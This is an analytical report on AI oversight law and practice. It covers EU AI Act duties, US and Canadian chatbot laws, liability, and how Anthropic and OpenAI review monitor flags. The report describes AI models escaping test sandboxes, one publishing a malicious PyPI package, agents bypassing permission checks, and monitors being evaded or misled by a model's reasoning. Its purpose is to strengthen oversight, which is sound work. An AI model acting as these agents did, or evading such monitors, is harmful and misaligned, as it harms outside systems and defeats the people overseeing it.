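The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. The European Commission's *Article 14* bars a deployer from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Article 12 requires the log to identify those people, so an inspector could check whether anyone looked at the match and who did. EU or national law can waive the two-person rule as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the uses where a wrong match could do the most damage.

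Article 14 requires other high-risk systems to be designed so that people can detect anomalies, override the output and stop the system. Providers must also help these people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Requiring this awareness is sensible given the experiments on reviewers, but it doesn't give reviewers more time to read.

The European Commission's *Article 26* comes closer to a staffing rule, requiring deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A regulator could reasonably argue that a reviewer with 43 seconds per flag lacks support, or that someone who has never studied air bags lacks the competence to judge air bag failures. But the article sets no deadline or minimum share of flags that must be read, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. *EU AI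 Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. The IAPP would rather see a named reviewer, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route and a record of what happened.

Article 26 also requires a deployer to suspend a system and inform the authorities when it has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may present certain serious risks. The deployer must report a serious incident immediately once it has "identified" one. An unread flag could arguably give a company reason to consider a risk, since the warning is in its own records, but it is harder to argue that the company has identified an incident that none of its staff has looked at.

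Article 72, in the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX*, gives providers a separate duty after sale to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform. Software could do most of that analysis. The EU originally planned a binding template listing what each monitoring plan must contain, and that list could have included human review. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the Commission now only has to issue guidance, by September 2, 2027.

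### When the European duties start

The duties in Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 were due to apply from August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the amendments that postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the changes partly by delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

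Article 72 has formally applied since August 2026 because it was not among the postponed provisions. But the rules that define which systems are high-risk were postponed, so providers probably have little to do under Article 72 until December 2027.

The Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. A lender that installs a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without these logging and oversight duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

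Since August 2025, Article 55 of the Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents. It does not specify how many flags a person must read to find those incidents.

### American laws on chatbots and frontier models

California's *SB 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which give human-like responses and can sustain a relationship with a user. Operators must have a protocol to prevent suicidal content and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

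Software can do all of this without a human reviewer. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued, but the reports can't identify users. From these reports, the state couldn't distinguish 100 referrals to one teenager from single referrals to 100 people, and it wouldn't learn whether anyone noticed a user who repeatedly triggered referrals.

A newer California law, *SB 1119* (California Legislature, 2026), requires some warnings to reach a person. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 10. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law, named after Adam Raine, requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and that companies could face liability for failing to act. OpenAI supported the law. An earlier version, described in a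 California Legislature analysis, set a 12-hour deadline and covered only accounts connected to a parent's.

This sends the flag to a parent instead of a reviewer. Because the alerts are spread over many families, there is no central backlog. But the company doesn't have to read the alerts itself, so it has less reason to make them more precise. A company worried about liability might send every low-confidence flag, and parents who receive several false alarms may stop opening them. Parental alerts also don't help adult users, or teenagers whose parents are part of the danger.

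New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and to refer users to crisis services. As in SB 243, the required response goes to the user, and no employee has to read the conversation.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and takes effect in 2027.

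Under SB 53, the 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. If the evidence sits unread in a log for seven months, the developer can still report the incident on time. Most of the incidents described earlier would not have met the law's definition, because it generally requires death, injury or a link to catastrophic risk.

SB 53 could still create an enforceable duty to read the flags. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company's framework promised that staff would review serious flags within a week, California's attorney general could penalise the company if they didn't. The law does not require companies to make that promise, though, and a cautious lawyer might advise against it.

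Banking rules are stricter than the AI laws above, none of which makes a backlog itself a violation. A bank must report suspicious activity by a fixed deadline and run a monitoring programme with enough staff to meet it, which is why regulators could penalise Block and Coinbase for alerts that nobody had reviewed.

### Canada after Tumbler Ridge

Canada's private-sector privacy law lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security, but does not require it to. Another law requires internet services to notify the police if they have reasonable grounds to believe that someone is using them to commit a child sexual abuse material offence, but it expressly does not require them to search for such material.

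After the shooting, Owen and Hayes proposed in a brief to ministers that a revised Online Harms Act cover chatbots. The government's earlier online harms bill, which focused on social media, died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The referral criteria and police contacts in O'Leary's letter are OpenAI's own commitments, which the company can change more easily than a statute.

A Canadian law requiring companies to report threats would not necessarily require staff to look for them. OpenAI's reviewers had already read the Tumbler Ridge account, so a reporting duty with a lower threshold might have changed the result. The same duty might never apply to a user whose flags nobody opens.

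### Why it matters who opened the file

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government but not by private companies. If a company's employee has already opened a file, the police can generally look at the same file without a warrant, because they learn nothing beyond what the private search revealed. Courts disagree about whether this rule, called the private search doctrine, applies when only software has examined the file.

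In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software flagged four images attached to a man's emails because their hashes, or digital fingerprints, matched those of images that Google employees had previously identified as child sexual abuse material. Google automatically reported the four images to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the clearing house for such reports, without anyone opening them. The center passed them on, also unopened. An investigator then viewed them without a warrant and used what he saw to get warrants for the man's email account and home.

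The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled that this first viewing was an unlawful search. Google had reported only a general category for the images, and the investigator learned much more by opening them. An employee's earlier look at a matching image in someone else's account did not count as a search of this man's files. The court vacated his conviction.

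| Court | Case | Could police open a hash-matched file that no employee had opened? |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | *United States v. Reddick* (2018) | Yes |
| Sixth Circuit | *United States v. Miller* (2020) | Yes |
| Ninth Circuit | *United States v. Wilson* (2021) | No, not without a warrant |
| Second Circuit | *United States v. Maher* (2024) | No, but the conviction stood because police had acted in good faith |

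The disagreement affects how quickly the police can act on a flag. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in 2024 that platforms often failed to indicate whether an employee had viewed a reported file. Investigators then needed a warrant to open it, even if someone at the company had already looked. A company can avoid this delay by having a person check the file and recording that they did. But checking millions of files would take a very large team and expose more employees to traumatic images.

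Chatbot flags would probably be harder for the police to use than hash matches. In *Miller*, the Sixth Circuit relied on the near certainty that two files with the same hash are identical. A classifier's 60% score for violence is only an estimate, so even a court that agreed with *Miller* might require a warrant for the conversation. The police can still act without one in an emergency, and *Wilson* doesn't prevent a company from reading its own logs or warning anyone.

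The Fourth Amendment also complicates any law that would force companies to read the flags. If the government compels a private search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent, and the search must then meet constitutional standards. In 1989 the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that private railroads carried out under federal safety rules, although it upheld the tests as reasonable. The federal law on child abuse material avoids much of this problem because it requires providers to report material once they have actual knowledge of it, but expressly doesn't require them to search for it.

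A duty to read flags could therefore make some of the evidence harder to use in court. This is a reason to draft the duty carefully, perhaps as a safety rule that doesn't require companies to hand everything to the police. The objection is weaker when the aim is to stop an AI agent or help a suicidal user, since neither usually depends on a criminal conviction.

### Does reading create liability?

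Companies may also worry that reading flags makes them easier to sue. Several of these laws apply only once a company discovers, identifies or has actual knowledge of a problem. A reviewer who opens a flag gives the company that knowledge and usually leaves a dated record of it. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses the flag and someone is hurt, the victim's lawyers can use that record as evidence.

The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits show the risk, because their most damaging allegations are about what employees read and recommended. The family in the Raine case has to rely more on what the software detected.

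American courts created a similar incentive in the 1990s. In 1991 a federal court in New York ruled that CompuServe, an online service, was not liable for a defamatory publication it had not reviewed and had no reason to know about. Four years later a New York state court treated a competitor, Prodigy, as the publisher of its users' posts, partly because it moderated its message boards. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which protects online services from most lawsuits over what their users post, whether or not they moderate it. Courts have not settled how far that protection extends to text a company's own chatbot writes.

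Not reading the flags can also create liability. In a negligence case, a plaintiff can often argue that the defendant should have known of a danger, even if it didn't. A company whose own software flagged a user hundreds of times would find it hard to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that therapists may have to protect a patient's intended victim if they recognise a serious danger, or should have recognised it by the standards of their profession.

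*Tarasoff*, however, depended on the special relationship between therapist and patient. People generally have no duty to control a stranger's behaviour, even if they know it is dangerous. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn the police. If the court agrees, whether the company knew of the danger may not matter to those claims. Otherwise, the court will still have to decide what the company should have done.

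In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court treated a defendant as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A manager who ordered staff not to open the highest-scoring flags could come close to meeting that standard. An overloaded team with a long backlog probably would not, because it isn't deliberately avoiding the flags.

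Company directors can also face claims from shareholders. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after a listeria outbreak killed three people. Managers had received positive test results for years, but the complaint plausibly alleged that the board had no system for hearing about food safety. This resembles a failure to escalate flags more than a failure to read them. The ruling helps shareholders rather than victims, but it gives boards a reason to find out what happens to serious flags.

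None of these rulings decides whether an AI company is liable for leaving a chatbot flag unread, and the Raine and Tumbler Ridge cases have not produced a decision on that point either.

The reply is also incomplete, because it is most persuasive against a company that flags outputs and then ignores the flags. A company that never scans its traffic has no flags for a plaintiff to cite. Heavier liability for ignored warnings could therefore encourage some companies to stop scanning, unless the law also requires them to scan.

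If a company's legal duty began when its software raised a serious flag, whether or not anyone opened it, the company would gain much less by leaving flags unread. Lawmakers could also protect reviewers who make reasonable mistakes, much as federal law already limits providers' liability when they report child abuse material. Companies would still set the threshold for a flag, so a regulator would have to check that they had not raised the threshold just to keep the queue short.

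## How can one tell whether flagging is real oversight?

A flag prevents harm only if someone acts on it in time. The deadline is the moment after which nobody can undo the damage, and four delays count against it:

T_flag + T_queue + T_read + T_act < T_harm

T_flag is the time from the suspicious event until the software flags it. T_queue is the wait until a person opens the flag, T_read is the time that person needs to reach a verdict, and T_act is the time needed to carry out a response. T_harm is the time from the suspicious event to the deadline.

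Suppose a monitor flags an event after 30 minutes, the flag waits 18 hours because the reviewers have gone home, and reading it and stopping the agent each take 30 minutes. The total is 19.5 hours. An instant monitor would save only 30 minutes, whereas a night shift could bring the total below two hours. A short average wait is not enough if the serious flags arrive at night, because the condition has to hold for each serious flag.

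### Four deadlines compared

| Case | Time available | What could have been fast enough |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5's malicious package on PyPI | About an hour from publication to removal | Blocking the upload, or a flag on an earlier step |
| The break-ins during Anthropic's security tests | Part of a run lasting 10 to 34 hours | A monitor that scans during the run, with someone on call |
| Adam Raine's chats, by his family's account | Several months of increasing flags | A weekly count of flags per account |
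| Tumbler Ridge | About eight months from the ban to the attack | Almost any review that led to a referral |

In the OpenAI incident described earlier, a person opened the flag within 18 minutes, but the company took about 2 hours and 48 minutes in total to stop the run. That response would have been too slow for the package, but it could have prevented harm in a ten-hour run if the first warning had come at least three hours before the damage.

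According to Anthropic, before uploading the package, the model first tried to use credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency, because it needed to pay for a phone number to register an email address. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. A monitor that flagged the attempted payments would probably have given a reviewer more time than one that flagged the upload.

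In the Raine case, nobody could have known in advance how soon someone needed to intervene. A weekly count of flags might have revealed the trend, but it can't help someone in the last hours of a crisis. A company would need a faster way to review the most urgent messages.

At Tumbler Ridge, the first three delays were short enough. OpenAI's staff read the conversations in June and decided not to call the police, so T_act never ended, and faster reading would not have changed the outcome.

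### When later review still helps

Later review can prevent damage that builds up slowly and stop someone from repeating an attack. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company has seen attackers use a customer's hijacked account against that same customer, and it caught several of these attacks only by examining many requests over time. This is one of its reasons for moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. Customers who had arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing would lose some privacy.

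People can also reverse some harms after the event. In its April risk update, Anthropic describes offline monitoring as a defence against "the threats that we can recover from". When staff find a harmful action, the company expects them to reverse it where appropriate, then look for similar actions and reverse those too. This works for a bad code change that nobody has relied on yet, but not for a stolen password that someone has already used.

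A company can learn from a review even when it comes too late for the victims. After the break-ins, Anthropic scanned transcripts of its recent internal tests and found that models had exploited various mistakes in the setup of their sealed environments. None of these mistakes had led to the compromise of an outside system, so staff could start fixing them before that happened.

After its staff read the logs, Anthropic also turned the break-ins into a new test for its models. Each model gets a hacking exercise on a simulated internet that it can solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably inflated, because the software running the test is designed to provoke bad behaviour.

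None of this is possible without a log. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* also describes an employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

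### When only blocking will do

An agent that publishes malware, sends a false tip to the police or pays a fraudster has usually caused the harm before anyone could read a flag. The operator has to block actions like these or hold them until a person approves them, the way Besanson's design holds purchase orders.

Anthropic moved towards blocking after July 2026. It concluded that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and paused its cybersecurity tests while it added others. The main addition was the blocking classifier mentioned earlier, which detects unexpected internet access and attempts to aggressively probe or escape a test environment. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

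Previously, someone had to find the transcript and respond before the model did any damage. Now they read the alert after the run has ended, so a delay of several hours matters much less. They still have to work out what the model was doing and whether other runs have the same problem.

Ending the task is an important part of the design. Anthropic replayed the July break-ins with a different classifier, from the "auto mode" of its coding tool Claude Code, which refuses a dangerous action but lets the agent continue. In a limited number of trials, Mythos 5 often responded to a refusal by trying something similar. The classifier would have refused 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because that run resembled an ordinary hacking exercise, which the classifier had instructions to allow.

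A classifier can also block too much. The cybersecurity filters on Anthropic's public models would have stopped all three July break-ins, but within the first 7,000 tokens, because the task itself was to attack a computer. Nobody could measure a model's hacking ability with those filters on. The new classifier avoids much of this problem by screening for attempts to leave the test environment. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the break-ins, though it built them after studying those cases.

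Anthropic also deployed a similar classifier in the higher-risk environments where its models train. A model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it may learn to evade detection, so the company modified this version to avoid encouraging that. By the end of August most training had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed human review. Some outside organisations test Anthropic's unreleased models without the usual safeguards. Anthropic has asked them to monitor each run continuously, end any run that leaves its permitted scope and alert a person.

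To judge the new system, an outsider would need to know how often the classifier ends harmless runs and how long staff take to answer its alerts. If the classifier stops too many legitimate tests, employees will be tempted to turn it off.

### What an outsider should ask for

Seven pieces of evidence would show most of what happens to a flag.

| What to ask for | What a bad answer looks like |
|---|---|
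| Read rate by severity | One overall percentage, or a number of items read without the total |
| Time to first read | An average that leaves out flags nobody has opened |
| Age of the backlog | "The queue is empty", with no count of the flags that software closed |
| Random checks of unflagged and dismissed items | The precision of the flags that people read |
| Seeded tests | The share of planted attacks that the first monitor flagged |
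| A named person with power to act | The name of a department, or an organisational chart |
| A record of actions taken | A count of "resolved" flags |

The overall read rate can be high even when staff leave most of the severe flags unread. Suppose a company raises 950 minor flags and 50 severe ones in a week, and its staff read 900 of the minor ones and 10 of the severe ones. The overall read rate is 91%, but the rate for severe flags is 20%.

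The average time to first read can mislead in a similar way. If staff open 95 flags after ten minutes and five after three days, the average is about 3.8 hours, which describes none of them. A better figure to publish would be the share of flags that staff open before a stated deadline, with unread flags counted as late once the deadline passes.

The age of the backlog is harder to disguise, as long as the company reports how old the oldest unread flag is and how many flags are past the deadline. But a queue can also be empty because flags never reach it, as The Next Web reported of Anthropic's contractor platforms.

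Random checks have to cover unflagged traffic as well as flags that software discarded or people dismissed, because precision alone doesn't measure missed harm. A second reviewer should reread some of the dismissed flags without knowing the first reviewer's verdict.

The named person matters because reading flags is useless if the reader can't stop anything. An outsider could ask who was on duty at 3 a.m. last Sunday and whether that person could have stopped a run without calling anyone. The answer should include a deputy. If a dozen people must meet to decide, the company should count the meeting time in T_act.

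A record of actions should give the date, the decision, the reason and what changed afterwards for each serious flag. A count of resolved flags does not distinguish a suspended account from a mistaken dismissal. Coinbase's alerts, for example, looked resolved until auditors checked them.

Companies can improve nearly all of these figures without improving oversight. Staff could open every flag for two seconds to shorten the time to first read, or label fewer flags "severe" to raise the read rate for that group. Seeded tests are the hardest to game, because the tester knows which items are bad and can see how far each one got in the review process. But the planted items must be realistic attacks, and reviewers must not know which ones they are.

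All seven questions also depend on a monitor scanning the traffic. GovAI's first recommended disclosure is therefore the share of AI outputs a company monitors in each kind of use. Without this figure, a company could report perfect results for its employees' coding agents while leaving its riskiest tests unmonitored.

### Anthropic's seeded test

Anthropic's one published test of a later stage used five transcripts from an internal exercise in which people attacked its systems. The company first checked whether its prompt-and-reply monitor would flag them. An early version flagged four and a later version flagged all five.

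Staff then placed the same five transcripts in a day's traffic to test the second-stage filter and the layered summaries, which together surfaced four of them. Anthropic calls this a simple evaluation and doesn't explain why the fifth was missed. The test ended when the transcripts surfaced, so it doesn't show whether a researcher would have recognised the attacks, how long that would have taken or whether anyone would have acted.

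Four out of five is 80%, but the test can hardly tell a good filter from a bad one. If a filter passes on each attack with probability p, the chance that it passes on at least four of five is:

5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

A very poor filter, one that loses half of all attacks, would do at least as well as Anthropic's about 19% of the time. A filter that passes on 95% of attacks would still lose at least one of the five about 23% of the time. Even a perfect score would have ruled out only true pass-on rates below about 55%, at the 95% confidence level.

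By the rule of three, a company would need about 30 test cases with no losses to show that its filter passes on at least 90% of attacks, and about 300 to show 99%. These numbers assume that the cases are independent. Five transcripts from the same exercise may well resemble one another, and would then provide less evidence than five independent ones.

Which attacks a monitor catches matters as much as how many. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's offline monitoring. Of ten attack strategies that took medium effort, the newer monitor largely stopped the equivalent of seven and a half, but it caught almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy. An average across strategies would hide that gap, and a model that had found the best strategy would use only that one.

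One also cannot reliably estimate how many attacks the whole process catches by multiplying separate test results. If a monitor, a filter and a reader each recognise 80% of attacks independently, all three will recognise about 51%. But the true share could be much higher if all three miss the same difficult cases, or lower if the filter tends to discard the subtle attacks that the monitor catches. In an end-to-end test, the company measures this share directly by sending planted transcripts through every stage and recording what the reader does. Anthropic did not run such a test on transcripts designed to deceive its system.

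Better testing could take little of the reviewers' time. Anthropic's researchers read about 50 transcripts a week, so planting one test transcript a week would make up at most about 2% of their reading and produce 52 results a year. The company changes its filters regularly, though, so earlier results may no longer apply. After each change, it could rerun the old test transcripts through the automated stages, which would take no reviewer time unless something went wrong.

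### AI models as first readers

Anthropic has roughly 100,000 flags a week, so something other than a person has to read most of them first. An AI model can read every flag within minutes, without tiring. If it can also pause an agent, it can act in time when no human reviewer could.

How much a monitor catches depends on how it is set up. Anthropic tested its prompt-and-reply monitor on 69 sessions in which Mythos Preview had completed a secret side task. The monitor caught 70% of them when it gave an immediate verdict and 93% when it reasoned in writing first. Anthropic's other monitor caught 96% of a set of stealthy test conversations, but only 72% of short invented passages of dangerous reasoning. It sometimes missed cases in which the model considered a harmful action and then rejected it.

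An AI reader can also be too easily persuaded by the reasoning it reads. Anthropic's monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI run, but about 50% once staff removed the model's reasoning. Removing the reasoning everywhere would not solve the problem, because in another break-in the monitor detected the harm only when the model described it. It might be sensible to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and send a person the cases where the verdicts differ.

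Companies often use one of their own models to monitor another, and the monitor might overlook misbehaviour by a model much like itself. Anthropic ran several small investigations that gave a monitor the chance to cover for another copy of itself, and saw nothing concerning. But the scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic relied largely on another Claude model to grade the results. A monitor from a different developer would be a useful check, although models from different companies can still share blind spots.

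Operators also need accurate severity scores, since a person may read only the transcripts that score eight or more. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tests how well 16 models score the severity of failures in AI coding sessions from 1 to 10. The researchers inserted failures such as exposed passwords and unwanted deletions into the sessions, so they knew what the models should find. A company could use the same method on its own transcripts before choosing a model or a cut-off score.

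AI readers are therefore a reasonable way to decide what people read first. Letting them close serious flags is riskier, unless the company reports how often people disagree with the AI readers in random checks.

### A queue that people do read

The United States has run a large review queue for aviation since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send confidential reports of hazards and mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA operates with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The need for it became clear in 1974, when a United Airlines flight had an incident in October that foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 in December, but the warning stayed within United.

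NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System received 106,087 reports in 2023, or 408 per working day, according to the *ASRS Program Briefing*. Two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each report within five working days. Intake has since grown, and *CALLBACK*, the system's newsletter, now puts it at more than 10,000 reports in most months. *CALLBACK* mentions only one analyst screening each report, so the practice may have changed, or the newsletter's description may be less precise.

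Staffing is the least certain part. NASA's briefing gives the analysts' combined experience, more than 600 years, but not their number. An old, undated article from InvestigateWest, a news organisation, mentions about ten part-time experts who reviewed all reports within three days. At five minutes per reading, having two people read every report in 2023 would have taken about 12 full-time reviewers. Ten part-time staff could have done that only by reading much faster, so either the team has grown or the first reading is very brief.

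An expert briefly reads every report. That may be enough for a first reading, because the analysts also group reports of the same event and choose the hardest cases for detailed analysis, which can include a call to the person who sent the report. InvestigateWest put the share of reports that received full processing at 20%.

The analysts also pass on what they find. NASA's briefing lists 1,556 alerts by subject from 2014 to 2023, or about one for every 600 reports. That fits the 120 to 160 a year that NASA (2021) gave in a presentation. After one alert, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X that marked a closed area and move it closer to the runway. After another, the FAA arranged to correct a chart that showed a different direction for a holding pattern than a second chart did. The analysts can't order such fixes, because the system has no direct authority to correct safety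 problems.

By NASA's own account, its queue does well on read rate, time to first read and records of action. Its briefing does not show how many serious hazards the analysts overlook, and a voluntary system can't measure the ones that nobody reports. To encourage reports, the FAA generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days and meets some other conditions.

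An AI company could copy the reading rule only if it had far fewer flags. Anthropic's 100,000 flags a week are about 49 times NASA's intake in 2023, and reading each one twice, for five minutes each time, would take 556 reviewers. NASA's reports are also better than most automated flags, because each comes from a person who thought something was wrong and took the trouble to describe it. A deadline of five working days would be too slow to stop an AI agent that is breaking into a computer, though it suits a faded marking or a faulty chart, which usually stays wrong until someone fixes it.

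### How Anthropic and OpenAI do on the checklist

Applied to the offline monitoring of internal agents at the two companies, the checklist has more gaps than answers.

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Read rate by severity | About 0.05% of all flags, by calculation. **By severity: can't be answered** | Moderate alerts went to staff. **Share of all alerts that staff read: can't be answered** |
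| Time to first read | "Almost always" within a week, for transcripts that people review | A 30-minute expectation for staff to clear an alert or pause the agent. **Actual times: can't be answered** |
| Age of the backlog | **Can't be answered** | **Can't be answered** |
| Random checks | Some random reading to check the models that score training and tests. **Discarded and dismissed flags: can't be answered** | A comparison with sessions that employees reported, which is not a random check. **Can't be answered** |
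| Seeded tests | Four of five passed one later stage. **Human verdicts: can't be answered** | Uses planted attacks to test its monitor. **Share that reach and convince a person: can't be answered** |
| Named person with power to act | Researchers escalate findings to other staff. **Who can stop a run: can't be answered** | New rules set out who must respond and who can stop a run. **Whether someone is always on duty: can't be answered** |
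| Record of actions | Several detailed incident reports. **Full record: can't be answered** | Several examples and a detailed incident report. **Full record: can't be answered** |

Anthropic does better on testing, because it published a figure for a stage after the first monitor and said which parts it had not tested. OpenAI does better on speed, because it gave its staff a deadline short enough to matter for some agent runs. But OpenAI responded more slowly in at least one incident, which is a reason to ask for its actual response times.

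Neither company's offline monitoring can reliably catch a fast, irreversible action in time to stop it. Anthropic's weekly reading suits slow or repeated problems, and OpenAI's monitor runs only after the session ends. Both companies depend on whatever blocks such actions before they happen.

The gaps also affect one-off searches of old logs. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar complains that Anthropic did not fully answer questions about the period, models and types of test covered by the 141,006 runs it reviewed. Without those details, an outsider can't tell how much the company left unsearched, however carefully it read the runs it did review.

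The companies have some of the missing answers. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR received private information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about how they used and monitored AI agents. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but not to make them very hard to stop.

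The companies could not veto the report, but they could redact private information or leave the project without public notice. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor central to its conclusions, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Those terms may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part, but they make it hard to use the report to fill in a separate checklist for each company. A future agreement could require every company to report a few standard figures. The age of the backlog would be an easy first choice, because a company needs only the arrival time of each unread flag to calculate it.
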